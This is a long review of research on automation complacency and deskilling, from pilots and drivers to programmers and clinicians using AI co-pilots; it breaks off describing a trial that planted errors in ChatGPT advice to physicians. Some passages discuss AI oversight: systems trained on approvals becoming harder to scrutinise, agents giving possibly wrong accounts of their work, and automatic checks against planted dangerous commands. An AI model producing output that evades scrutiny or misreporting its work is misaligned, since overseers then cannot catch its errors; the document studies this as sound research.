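# Automation complacency with AI co-pilots in programming and medicine

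## What research on pilots and drivers found

An AI co-pilot is an AI tool that proposes or carries out part of a professional's work while the professional remains responsible for the result. Programmers use them to write and change code, and clinicians use them to read medical images or suggest a diagnosis. Using a co-pilot safely relies on the professional to notice when it is wrong. Psychologists had studied people in that position for decades before the first AI co-pilots appeared, mostly in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and more recently in cars.

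The central term in this research is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for some time. The word "complacency" comes from accident reporting. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has a category for it, and *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of the aviation research, gives the definition as self-satisfaction that can lead to non-vigilance through an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The review's examples of failed monitoring include the Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that crashed near Miami on 29 December 1972. The crew was occupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding the aircraft's altitude. It is doubtful that self-satisfaction had much to do with this, and later research largely attributes such failures to pilots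 being busy with other tasks.

Automation bias, a related idea, means giving an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, so that its errors become the user's errors, as when a captain believes the position on the map display over a radio bearing that contradicts it. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a crew overlooks a failing instrument because the alerting system gives no warning. A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. Deskilling is the loss of a professional ability through lack of unaided practice. A pilot who learned to navigate by radio beacons but can no longer keep track of the aircraft's position without a computer has lost a skill, even if no flight has yet required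 it.

### The complacency experiments

For years, complacency was mainly a label that investigators applied after an accident. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tried to produce it in a laboratory. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they manually pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level. An automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions, and the participants had to supervise it.

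The same laboratory had described the set-up in more detail a year earlier, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). That report covers what appears to be the first of the two experiments in the later article, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43. The screen showed four gauges whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments, one pointer shifted off centre. Usually the automation caught the fault, a red light came on, and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed lit, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key; missing it was an omission error.

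The experimenters varied how consistently the automation performed. In the constant condition, it caught 14 of 16 faults (87.5%) in every block for half the participants and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the rest. In the variable condition, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the monitoring was automated, but also told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

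The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in each of the next eleven. After the fourth block, people with variable automation caught more than 80% of its failures, while the detection rate of people with constant automation stayed low. In the 1993 article, Parasuraman and colleagues put the start of the gap at about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the automation shut down entirely, so people had to detect every fault themselves. The constant group improved but still did not reach the level of the variable group.

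To the experimenters' surprise, it made no significant difference within the constant condition whether the automation missed two of the sixteen faults or seven. Parasuraman and colleagues had borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a premature cognitive commitment, a fixed attitude that forms when someone first encounters a device and strengthens when the device keeps behaving the same way. On that reading, consistent performance makes people complacent even when the automation is unreliable. The evidence is thin, though, because two dozen people spread over several subgroups could easily be too few to reveal a real difference, and both reliability levels were far below those of a working autopilot.

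The second experiment of the 1993 article removed the joystick and fuel tasks, so participants only had to monitor the gauges. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. This showed that participants with other tasks had missed faults because they were looking elsewhere, not because they were unable to see them.

### When a missed failure counts as complacency

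Pilots and drivers are sometimes right to look away from the automation, which makes complacency hard to measure across the whole field. A missed failure shows complacency only if someone checking at reasonable intervals would have caught it.

Each gauge fault lasted ten seconds before the computer reset it. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds, and recognised faults at once, would catch about half of the automation's failures. To be sure of catching them all, the participant would have to look at least every ten seconds, or 60 times per block. In the more reliable of the constant conditions, those 60 glances would reveal two failures, and the joystick target would be drifting in the meantime. A participant could sensibly decide to look less often, and would miss failures as a result. The low catch rate (the share of a tool's errors that the person checking it notices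 and stops) would then reflect the demands of the task.

The 1992 experiment is less vulnerable to this objection than most, because it included a comparison group with the same tasks and instructions. People in the variable condition caught far more failures, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the joystick or fuel tasks, so it was evidently possible to check more without neglecting those tasks. The subgroup with the least reliable automation provides stronger evidence. It faced seven failures in each block, against an average of four and a half in the variable condition, so its members should rationally have checked more often, but their detection rates gave no evidence that they did. The small sample is again a weakness, since finding no significant differences among 24 people does not prove that the extra checking left the other tasks unaffected.

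Even when the checking schedule is known, a second ambiguity remains, because the person may have looked and judged wrongly. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that errors with computer aids often look like complacency when the real cause is how people make each decision under uncertainty, which depends on the difficulty of the case, their own skill and the design of the aid. Inspecting a doubtful signal and siding with the computer is a different mistake from never inspecting it, but both produce the same catch rate. To tell them apart, researchers need a record of what the person looked at, or at least a measure of how well the same person does without the aid.

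### Why attention drifts, and which remedies are weak

The most influential account of these findings is Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which puts attention at the centre of both phenomena. People with several tasks have to divide their limited attention. If they neglect a joystick target for a few seconds, it drifts visibly, whereas a gauge under automatic control usually looks the same as before. Each uneventful check makes the next one seem less worthwhile, and because the automation deals with most faults, skipping a check usually has no consequences. People therefore shift their attention to the tasks that demand it. The review attributes automation bias to similar processes, in which users take in the system's advice but don't go on to gather the evidence that would contradict it.

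Two findings fit this account well. First, complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Second, Jones and Endsley, whose work Gawron summarises, analysed 143 incidents from real flights in which crews had lost track of their situation, all received by the reporting system between January 1986 and May 1992. Failure to monitor was the major problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Jones and Endsley counted over-reliance on automation as a separate cause, and it was less frequent.

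Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, as one would expect if the problem lies in how attention responds to a steady system. Automation bias also affects decisions made by teams, so adding a second person does not guarantee safety. The 1992 experiment is a small example of a warning failing, since participants became complacent even though the experimenters had told them that the automation would miss faults.

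Experience can also fail to prevent over-reliance. In a study by Riley that Gawron describes, people sorted characters into letters and numbers and could hand the task to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of students used the system in normal conditions, and 50% did under high workload. When Riley repeated the study with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout a period when it was failing. The two results suggest that people do not always rely too heavily on machines. The more common fault among the students may have been under-reliance, which means rejecting a tool's output when it is right.

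Some people also seem more prone to complacency than others. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a 20-item questionnaire to measure this tendency, including a statement about saving time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. In 2001, Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 undergraduates, along with a monitoring task much like the one above, and those who scored high on complacency were worse at spotting failures. Gawron reports their conclusion that personality partly determines who becomes complacent. But the questionnaire may have identified people who are inattentive in general. The high scorers also did worse at tracking, which they did by hand without automation, and the questionnaire correlated at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts.

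Changing the automation has worked better against complacency than trying to change the operator. People kept monitoring automation when its reliability varied, but deliberately building an unreliable autopilot isn't practical. A more practical method is to return control to the operator from time to time, which *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes as an empirically well-understood way to prevent complacency. Taking over regularly also keeps the operator in practice.

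### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Concern about practice predates the laboratory work on attention. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Her starting point was that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator is left to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong.

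Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially the ability to judge when and how strongly to respond. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. When the operator has to take over, something has probably also gone wrong with the plant, and unusual actions are necessary. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but the automation has made the opposite likely.

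Diagnosing a problem requires knowledge that is hard to retrieve when seldom used and that develops only through acting on a process and seeing the results. An operator also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly switch from monitoring to control does not have that time. She also worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on supervisors who had gained their skills as manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

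In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system is close to impossible, though it looks easy. Vigilance studies going back to Mackworth in 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if designers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

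She recommended alarms, short periods of hands-on control in each shift and, where that isn't possible, practice on simulators. She advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting the system. Perhaps the final irony, she wrote, is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the largest investment in training the operator.

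Bainbridge argued this from known facts about memory and attention and offered no new experiment. Her argument leaves open how fast skills fade and whether all of them do. Short spells of automation seem harmless. In a companion study to the complacency experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people complete four cycles of ten minutes of manual work, ten minutes with one task automated, and ten more minutes of manual work. Performance was not significantly worse after the return to manual control. The study did not test the effects of a career spent with automation.

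### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US carriers in a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route and steps through it automatically. Each pilot flew with different combinations of automation switched on. A second pilot, working with the experimenters, carried out routine requests but offered no help.

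Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' hand-eye skills as a little rusty but largely intact. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in flying on raw instruments, without the autopilot or the flight director (a display that shows which control inputs to make), but only two said they still practised it. When they flew an arrival this way, they strayed from the assigned course on one occasion in 48. They missed 15% of their speed assignments by more than ten knots and 10% of their altitude assignments by more than 300 feet. With everything automated, the figures were 8% and 2%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The one clear weakness appeared with partial automation during a missed approach, when the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Pilots who steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on broke their speed limits 38% of the time,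 against 6% for those who had switched both aids off.

The pilots did worse at navigation. The experimenters took away the flight management computer and had them fly by radio beacons, which requires the pilot to follow the aircraft's progress and reset the equipment at each waypoint. None of the 16 reported recent practice at this. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, so they remembered the procedure, but they made errors in keeping track of the flight. Four pilots failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven missed the point where they should have broken off the approach, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without such an error.

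Casner and colleagues then tested the pilots with three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them. Pilots said that something was wrong in every case but one, but fewer took the steps that should follow. When the altimeter on their own side lagged, 69% compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 75% followed the faulty one far enough to set off an altitude alert, including all five who made no comparison. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to trigger the warning that shakes the control column, and half of them triggered it at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling failures in their regular training did no better than the others.

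Bainbridge's prediction that manual and cognitive skills would both decline thus fits the cognitive skills much better. The same difference had appeared in 1971, when Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots' control skills survived, but their procedural skills decayed. The airline pilots, by contrast, had flown more than 600 hours in the previous year and had in principle been supervising the computer that did their navigation. Roughly every two minutes, the experimenters asked them what they were thinking about. Under full automation, 20% of the answers were thoughts unrelated to the flight, compared with about 7% when the autopilot and flight director were off. The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76).

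Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following the automation's work closely, and lose them when their attention drifts. A correlation among 16 volunteers cannot establish this. Weaker navigators may simply be more distractible, and nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the researchers inferred the loss from the training the pilots remembered. The finding is still a reason to doubt that supervision alone counts as practice. Aviation rules already limit pilots who fly on instruments to six months without flying, on the assumption that skills need upkeep.

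### Drivers under partial automation

Partially automated cars steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road and dealing with hazards. Drivers get minimal training for this supervisory role and often have only a few seconds to react, much less time than a pilot at cruising altitude usually has.

In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, completed its inquiry into two crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In each crash, in early 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, drove into stationary vehicles at highway speed. Three people died in total. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes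 in 2024*.

A camera system monitored the driver in the San Antonio crash on 24 February, so the record of his attention is unusually detailed. Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* gives the NTSB's data. The car was travelling at 74 miles per hour, or nearly 109 feet per second. For almost all of the last five seconds, the driver was looking at the central screen, where he had been searching for a charging station. The system detected his eyes on the road for fractions of a second, about 3.6 seconds and again 1.6 seconds before impact. It had given him two visual and audible alerts in the preceding half minute.

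In this case, it is fairly clear that five seconds of looking almost entirely at a screen is too long on any reasonable schedule for checking the road. The NTSB reports that another driver came upon the same stopped Honda and changed lanes to avoid it. There was some dispute about how visible the Honda was at night. Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* reports that one driver who avoided it remembered no working lights, while investigators found that at least one taillight had been lit before the crash. Either way, a person watching the road had time to react.

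The Philadelphia crash, eight days later, is much weaker evidence about automation, because the driver might well have hit the stopped cars without it. The NTSB listed her impairment by alcohol first in the probable cause. She was also using a phone, and *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* quotes the NTSB's finding that she was driving about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB also counted over-reliance on BlueCruise among the causes and faulted Ford for letting the system run at that speed.

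Accident investigations generally lack that comparison. Drivers look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, and an agency that studies crashes does not see the trips on which distracted drivers avoided one. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told the agency's hearing in March 2026 that drivers with these systems engaged are much more likely than others to look at phones and screens, the Associated Press reported. Two crashes cannot show how large that difference is. Ford correctly pointed out that the investigators had found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise, but this is largely irrelevant because the drivers' task was to cover for the limits of a system that was working as built.

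The camera did not make up for the drivers' inattention. Skores reports that the NTSB found the monitoring systems missed glances away from the road, and in Philadelphia the phone was probably out of the camera's view. The board's vice chair, Michael Graham, said at the hearing that some of these systems have trouble detecting stationary vehicles, and that drivers can learn this only from an owner's manual that many of them never read through. How much checking a system needs depends on how often and where it fails, and most drivers can't learn that from driving, because the system may work without incident for months.

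## Three views on whether the findings carry over

Programmers and clinicians who use AI co-pilots are in much the same position as pilots flying on autopilot. But programmers can stop and test the AI's code, and physicians who read a chatbot's diagnosis rarely have to act within seconds. Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. Some expect the same failures as in the cockpit, because human attention has the same limits everywhere. Others expect professionals to check what needs checking, and think they can do without some of the skills they lose. Still others conclude that people monitor machines so badly that human checking should not be the main safeguard.

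### Attention is limited in every profession

The case for expecting the same failures rests on the mechanism that Parasuraman and Manzey described, in which people shift their attention from a system that rarely fails to tasks that demand it. That mechanism does not depend on flying. A physician with a full waiting room also has more urgent things to do than check an answer that is probably right. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, recalls the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for an AI's error when the AI had been right the last 20 times. The software consultancy Thoughtworks similarly warns programmers in *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2024) that a few good experiences make it tempting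 to review suggestions less carefully.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. The paper is mainly about agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. An agent's user must pursue a goal while also judging whether each step is safe, keeping track of the plan and foreseeing what might go wrong, and the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer": users cope by approving steps without looking closely, and they stop doing the underlying work, so they lose the knowledge they would need to recognise a mistake.

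Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train AI systems partly on users' approval, and a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly. Training on those approvals could produce systems whose output is easier to approve and harder to scrutinise. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) had already applied Bainbridge's argument to generative AI. When users evaluate a tool's work instead of producing their own, they lose touch with the surrounding task and get less feedback from it, which makes evaluation harder. Skills can also fade outside the cockpit and the control room. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had used an automated (non-AI) system for more than a decade. When they lost the system,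 they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the plan is still running. The difference is real, but it applies much less to a chatbot that only gives advice. Their evidence that users are already deteriorating is weaker than their argument about attention. Much of it consists of developers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays, neither of which measures how many errors a professional catches. Trials with planted errors are more direct. In one summarised by NEJM Clinician, physicians trained in AI scored lower after receiving flawed chatbot advice.

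Mitchell and Ghosh work for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works for the research institute Data & Society. Their conclusion does not obviously benefit either employer. Thoughtworks sells software development, so it gains if clients believe AI-written code needs expert attention. Wachter wrote a book on AI in medicine.

### Professionals choose what to check

In *The Age of De-Skilling*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) accepts that deskilling happens but argues that we should compare people who use AI with people who don't. Sailors gave up reading the stars for the sextant, and later the sextant for satellite navigation, and navigation improved each time. He makes the same argument about colonoscopy, where endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points after they began using AI, while pooled trials found that AI assistance raised detection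 by roughly 20 percent. These figures are in different units, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the loss as about 21 percent in relative terms, so AI improves detection overall only if the software is running most of the time.

Appiah's evidence for selective reliance is an experiment in which people and software classified pictures of similar birds. People were better than the software, and the two together beat either alone, because people trusted their own judgement when they were sure and used the software's advice when it had detected something they had missed. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the software was better, and people made the joint result worse by second-guessing it. Selective reliance therefore helped only where people already had good judgement, which deskilling could take away.

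He concedes much of Bainbridge's argument about unused skills. He recommends regular drills but doubts that everyone needs every skill. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation because of the threat of GPS jamming, but a few competent navigators may be enough for a fleet. That works because a fleet can call on its experts, so it would be less help to a physician alone on a night shift.

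In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and the chief innovation officer of the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that surgeons trained on laparoscopes and robots would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Some 15 to 20 years later, he says, they no longer need that skill, because the newer techniques can deal with many of the complications. This precedent is encouraging only if AI tools also become able to handle their own failures. Eric Poon of Duke Health, speaking at the same event, was less sure and asked which skills clinicians need to retain.

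Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, are more optimistic. They compare AI to the calculator, which freed mathematicians for harder problems, and expect clinicians to learn from AI suggestions because they have to review, confirm or override each one. They cite radiology residents who made fewer errors in scoring lung disease with an AI tool and whose agreement with one another rose by 22%. But clinicians learn this way only if they review the suggestions, and whether they do is in dispute. The residents' gains also came while they were using the tool. One of the review's nine authors, Kristian Samuelsson, sits on the board of the medical equipment company Getinge.

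The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has a stake in their role, likewise wants AI to assist physicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says physicians "have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

Programmers also say they check selectively. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were rushed or the task was trivial. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers controlled coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands over many steps) by approving plans and validating results. On this account, someone who reads the plan carefully can reasonably skim the individual steps. But that is sensible only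 if the agent follows the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that experienced developers assume it will, and that they assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

### Human checking should not be the main safeguard

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI working alone will probably provide better care than physicians who use AI, at least in cognitive tasks such as diagnosis. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, rejects Wachter's prediction that AI-aided physicians will offer the best care and that AI alone will be an "economy class". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

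Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that combining people with AI improved on people alone where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. The *JAMA* article attributes the worse results to deskilling and algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate.

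Checking an AI's answers can do harm. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, and a physician catches and corrects 40% of those errors, or two cases. If the physician also overrules three of the 95 correct answers, the total rises from five errors to six. A check reduces the number of errors only if it corrects more than it introduces, which gets harder as the AI improves. This count doesn't reflect how serious each error is, though, and a physician who stops one fatal dose but orders three unnecessary blood tests has done more good than harm.

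There are also reasons to doubt that the meta-analysis describes ordinary care. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) points out that nearly all of the *JAMA* authors' data come from written cases and simulated tasks. The *JAMA* authors also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. In one of their comparisons, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In one randomised trial they cite, real patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. The trial compared AI with standard care, so it does not show that a physician checking the AI would have made things worse.

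In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better performance on individual steps of care often does not help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI system improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. His objection also applies to inferring from better average scores that AI-assisted physicians provide better care.

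In programming, Anthropic argues for automatic checks. The company sells the coding agent Claude Code, which can ask the user for permission before acting (an approval prompt). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while its automatic check stopped 89%. But it also found that users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission requests, as one would expect if they choose what to check closely. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

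The argument also appears outside companies with something to sell. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, calls human review of general-purpose AI incoherent when the AI takes over the analysis. Proper review takes the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to free up, so an organisation cannot review the AI's work properly and still get the full saving. This seems right, but checking an answer is sometimes much quicker than producing it, and in those cases the organisation keeps a useful part of the saving.

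Commercial interests are strongest in this camp. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. Anthropic's customers get more use from an agent that doesn't stop to ask for approval. The medical and programming arguments also concern opposite faults. The worry in the *JAMA* article is that physicians overrule a correct AI, while Anthropic's is that users approve almost everything. Both faults could be real, but fixing one may well make the other worse.

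### How the tasks differ

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. The comparison below is rough because error rates vary widely between products and cases. Computer-aided detection (CADe) is software that marks suspected abnormalities on a medical image or live video. Endoscopists use it to find adenomas, which are precancerous growths.

| Task | Who starts the check | Time available | How often the tool errs | How soon an error shows | Whether the tool explains itself |
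|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot watching an autopilot | The pilot, unless an alarm sounds | Seconds to minutes | Very rarely | Often within minutes, on the instruments | Little; displays show its settings |
| Driver with partial automation | The driver, unless an alert sounds | Often a few seconds | Rarely on most roads | Within seconds, possibly as a crash | Hardly at all |
| Endoscopist with live CADe | The software for marked spots, the endoscopist for everything else | Seconds, while the tissue is in view | Often with false marks, less often with misses | At once for a false mark; years later or never for a missed adenoma | No; it marks a location |
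| Physician reading a chatbot's diagnosis | The physician, on reading the answer | Usually minutes or more | Depends on the case, and is hard to know | Days to years, or never | Yes, fluently |
| Programmer accepting a suggestion | The tool, by offering code to accept or reject | As long as the programmer likes | Fairly often | Seconds if the code fails to run, otherwise much later | Rarely, but the code is visible |
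| Programmer supervising an agent | The tool for approval prompts, the programmer for the finished work | Flexible, but there is much more to read | Depends on the length and difficulty of the task | Seconds if a test fails, otherwise perhaps after release | Yes, though its account may be wrong |

A pilot can miss a failing instrument by never looking at it, but a programmer has to accept a code suggestion before it is used, and a physician has usually asked for the chatbot's answer. Omission errors caused by not looking should therefore be rarer in these tasks, and commission errors more common. Endoscopists can make both kinds of error, because they may believe a false mark or relax where no mark appears. An agent's approval prompts also force a decision, but users who see dozens of them may start approving them out of habit.

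Programmers have more time than drivers, which should make them better monitors if they use it. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python and who each completed six tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function. The researchers planted an error that the automatic checks missed in a third of the tasks, and one that the checks caught in another third. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent before moving on.

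Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. This is a problem for selective reliance, because people who are wrongly confident don't know where to look harder. Expertise seemed to help. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent errors and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but part of the extra time probably went into repairing the code.

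The result does not establish complacency, because some participants saw evidence of the error and misread it, and Dissanayake and colleagues did not measure how many faults the same people would have left in code they wrote themselves. Also, nothing outside the laboratory depended on the code. In real projects, programmers have more reason to check but also more to read. One developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Agents also leave their users free to do other things. One interviewee chose to scroll through YouTube while the agent worked, which divided their attention as in the complacency experiments.

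In the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation was consistently less reliable did not monitor it significantly better. This gives some reason to doubt that programmers will watch a mediocre assistant more closely than a good one, even though frequent errors should keep people alert. If better assistants do make people careless, the total number of missed errors may still fall. For example, if a tool's error rate drops from 10% to 4% and its user's catch rate drops from 60% to 20%, the share of outputs with an uncaught error falls from 4% to 3.2%. A falling catch rate is therefore not enough to judge whether AI assistance is worth having.

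Quick feedback should teach people when to check, but a visible failure may make programmers careful only briefly. In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Physicians and endoscopists get even less help from feedback, because a missed adenoma or a wrong diagnosis may come to light years later, in another clinic.

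Explanations give an expert something to check, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study, led by Orson Xu, that tested this with nearly 800 people and an AI tool for skin conditions. For laypeople, explanations improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy stayed steady when the AI was wrong, which supports the expectation that experienced professionals can be selective. But physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

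### Where the views part

The most direct dispute is about missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues expect people to catch a smaller share of errors as they get used to a reliable tool. Appiah expects skilled people to treat the tool's output as a hypothesis to test. The *JAMA* paper is more concerned with physicians rejecting correct advice, so a study that counts only the AI errors people accept would not address that concern.

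Hardly anyone denies that automation causes some loss of skill, but people disagree about how much it matters. Unused cognitive skills may fade faster than manual ones, as the airline pilots' results suggested and research cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) also found. If so, diagnosis and code review are more at risk than handling an endoscope. The same paper describes an economic model in which a firm keeps its workers engaged, even though this somewhat reduces current output, because they will need the skill when the AI fails. The *JAMA* article treats deskilling as a further reason to let AI work alone, which only makes sense if the AI doesn't need humans to rescue it.

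Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. It is a separate problem from deskilling because a hospital cannot hold drills for a skill its staff never had. Even Oettl and colleagues, who are optimistic, consider never-skilling the greater long-term threat to medical education. The Association of American Medical Colleges reports that Wachter asks which old things medical students no longer need to learn. The answer depends on whether future physicians will have to check AI or only use it.

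Views also differ on whether better design can make people good monitors. Mitchell and colleagues think it can help, and propose that users record their own judgement before they see the AI's, take breaks and regularly work unaided. But they do not think better tools are enough unless organisations also change how they run supervision. If the policing argument is right, such measures use up the time the AI was meant to save. This leads to the last dispute, over whether a human check is worth doing, which depends on the errors it stops, the correct answers it spoils and what else the professional could have done with the time.

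Different results would weaken each view. The claim that limited attention produces the same failures everywhere would be weaker if busy professionals kept catching seeded errors at a steady rate after months with a reliable tool. The case for selective reliance would be weaker if people caught no more errors in high-stakes work than in trivial work, or if the loss of unaided skill harmed more patients during failures than the AI helped the rest of the time. The case against relying on human checks would be weaker if physicians working with an AI that outperforms them achieved better patient outcomes than the AI alone, or if programmers regularly stopped serious errors that automatic checks had missed.

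## Whether clinicians catch errors in a language model's advice

A large language model is an AI system that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT. Physicians usually read its answer because they asked for it, so the main risk is a commission error. Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient for which researchers know the correct diagnosis and can control the advice.

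### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors in the advice that ChatGPT-4o gave to physicians in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes with conventional reference sources, and could also consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with clinically significant errors for three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice.

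Three physicians graded the cases without knowing which group each answer came from. Under the scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (2025), participants earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their leading diagnosis and for sensible next steps.

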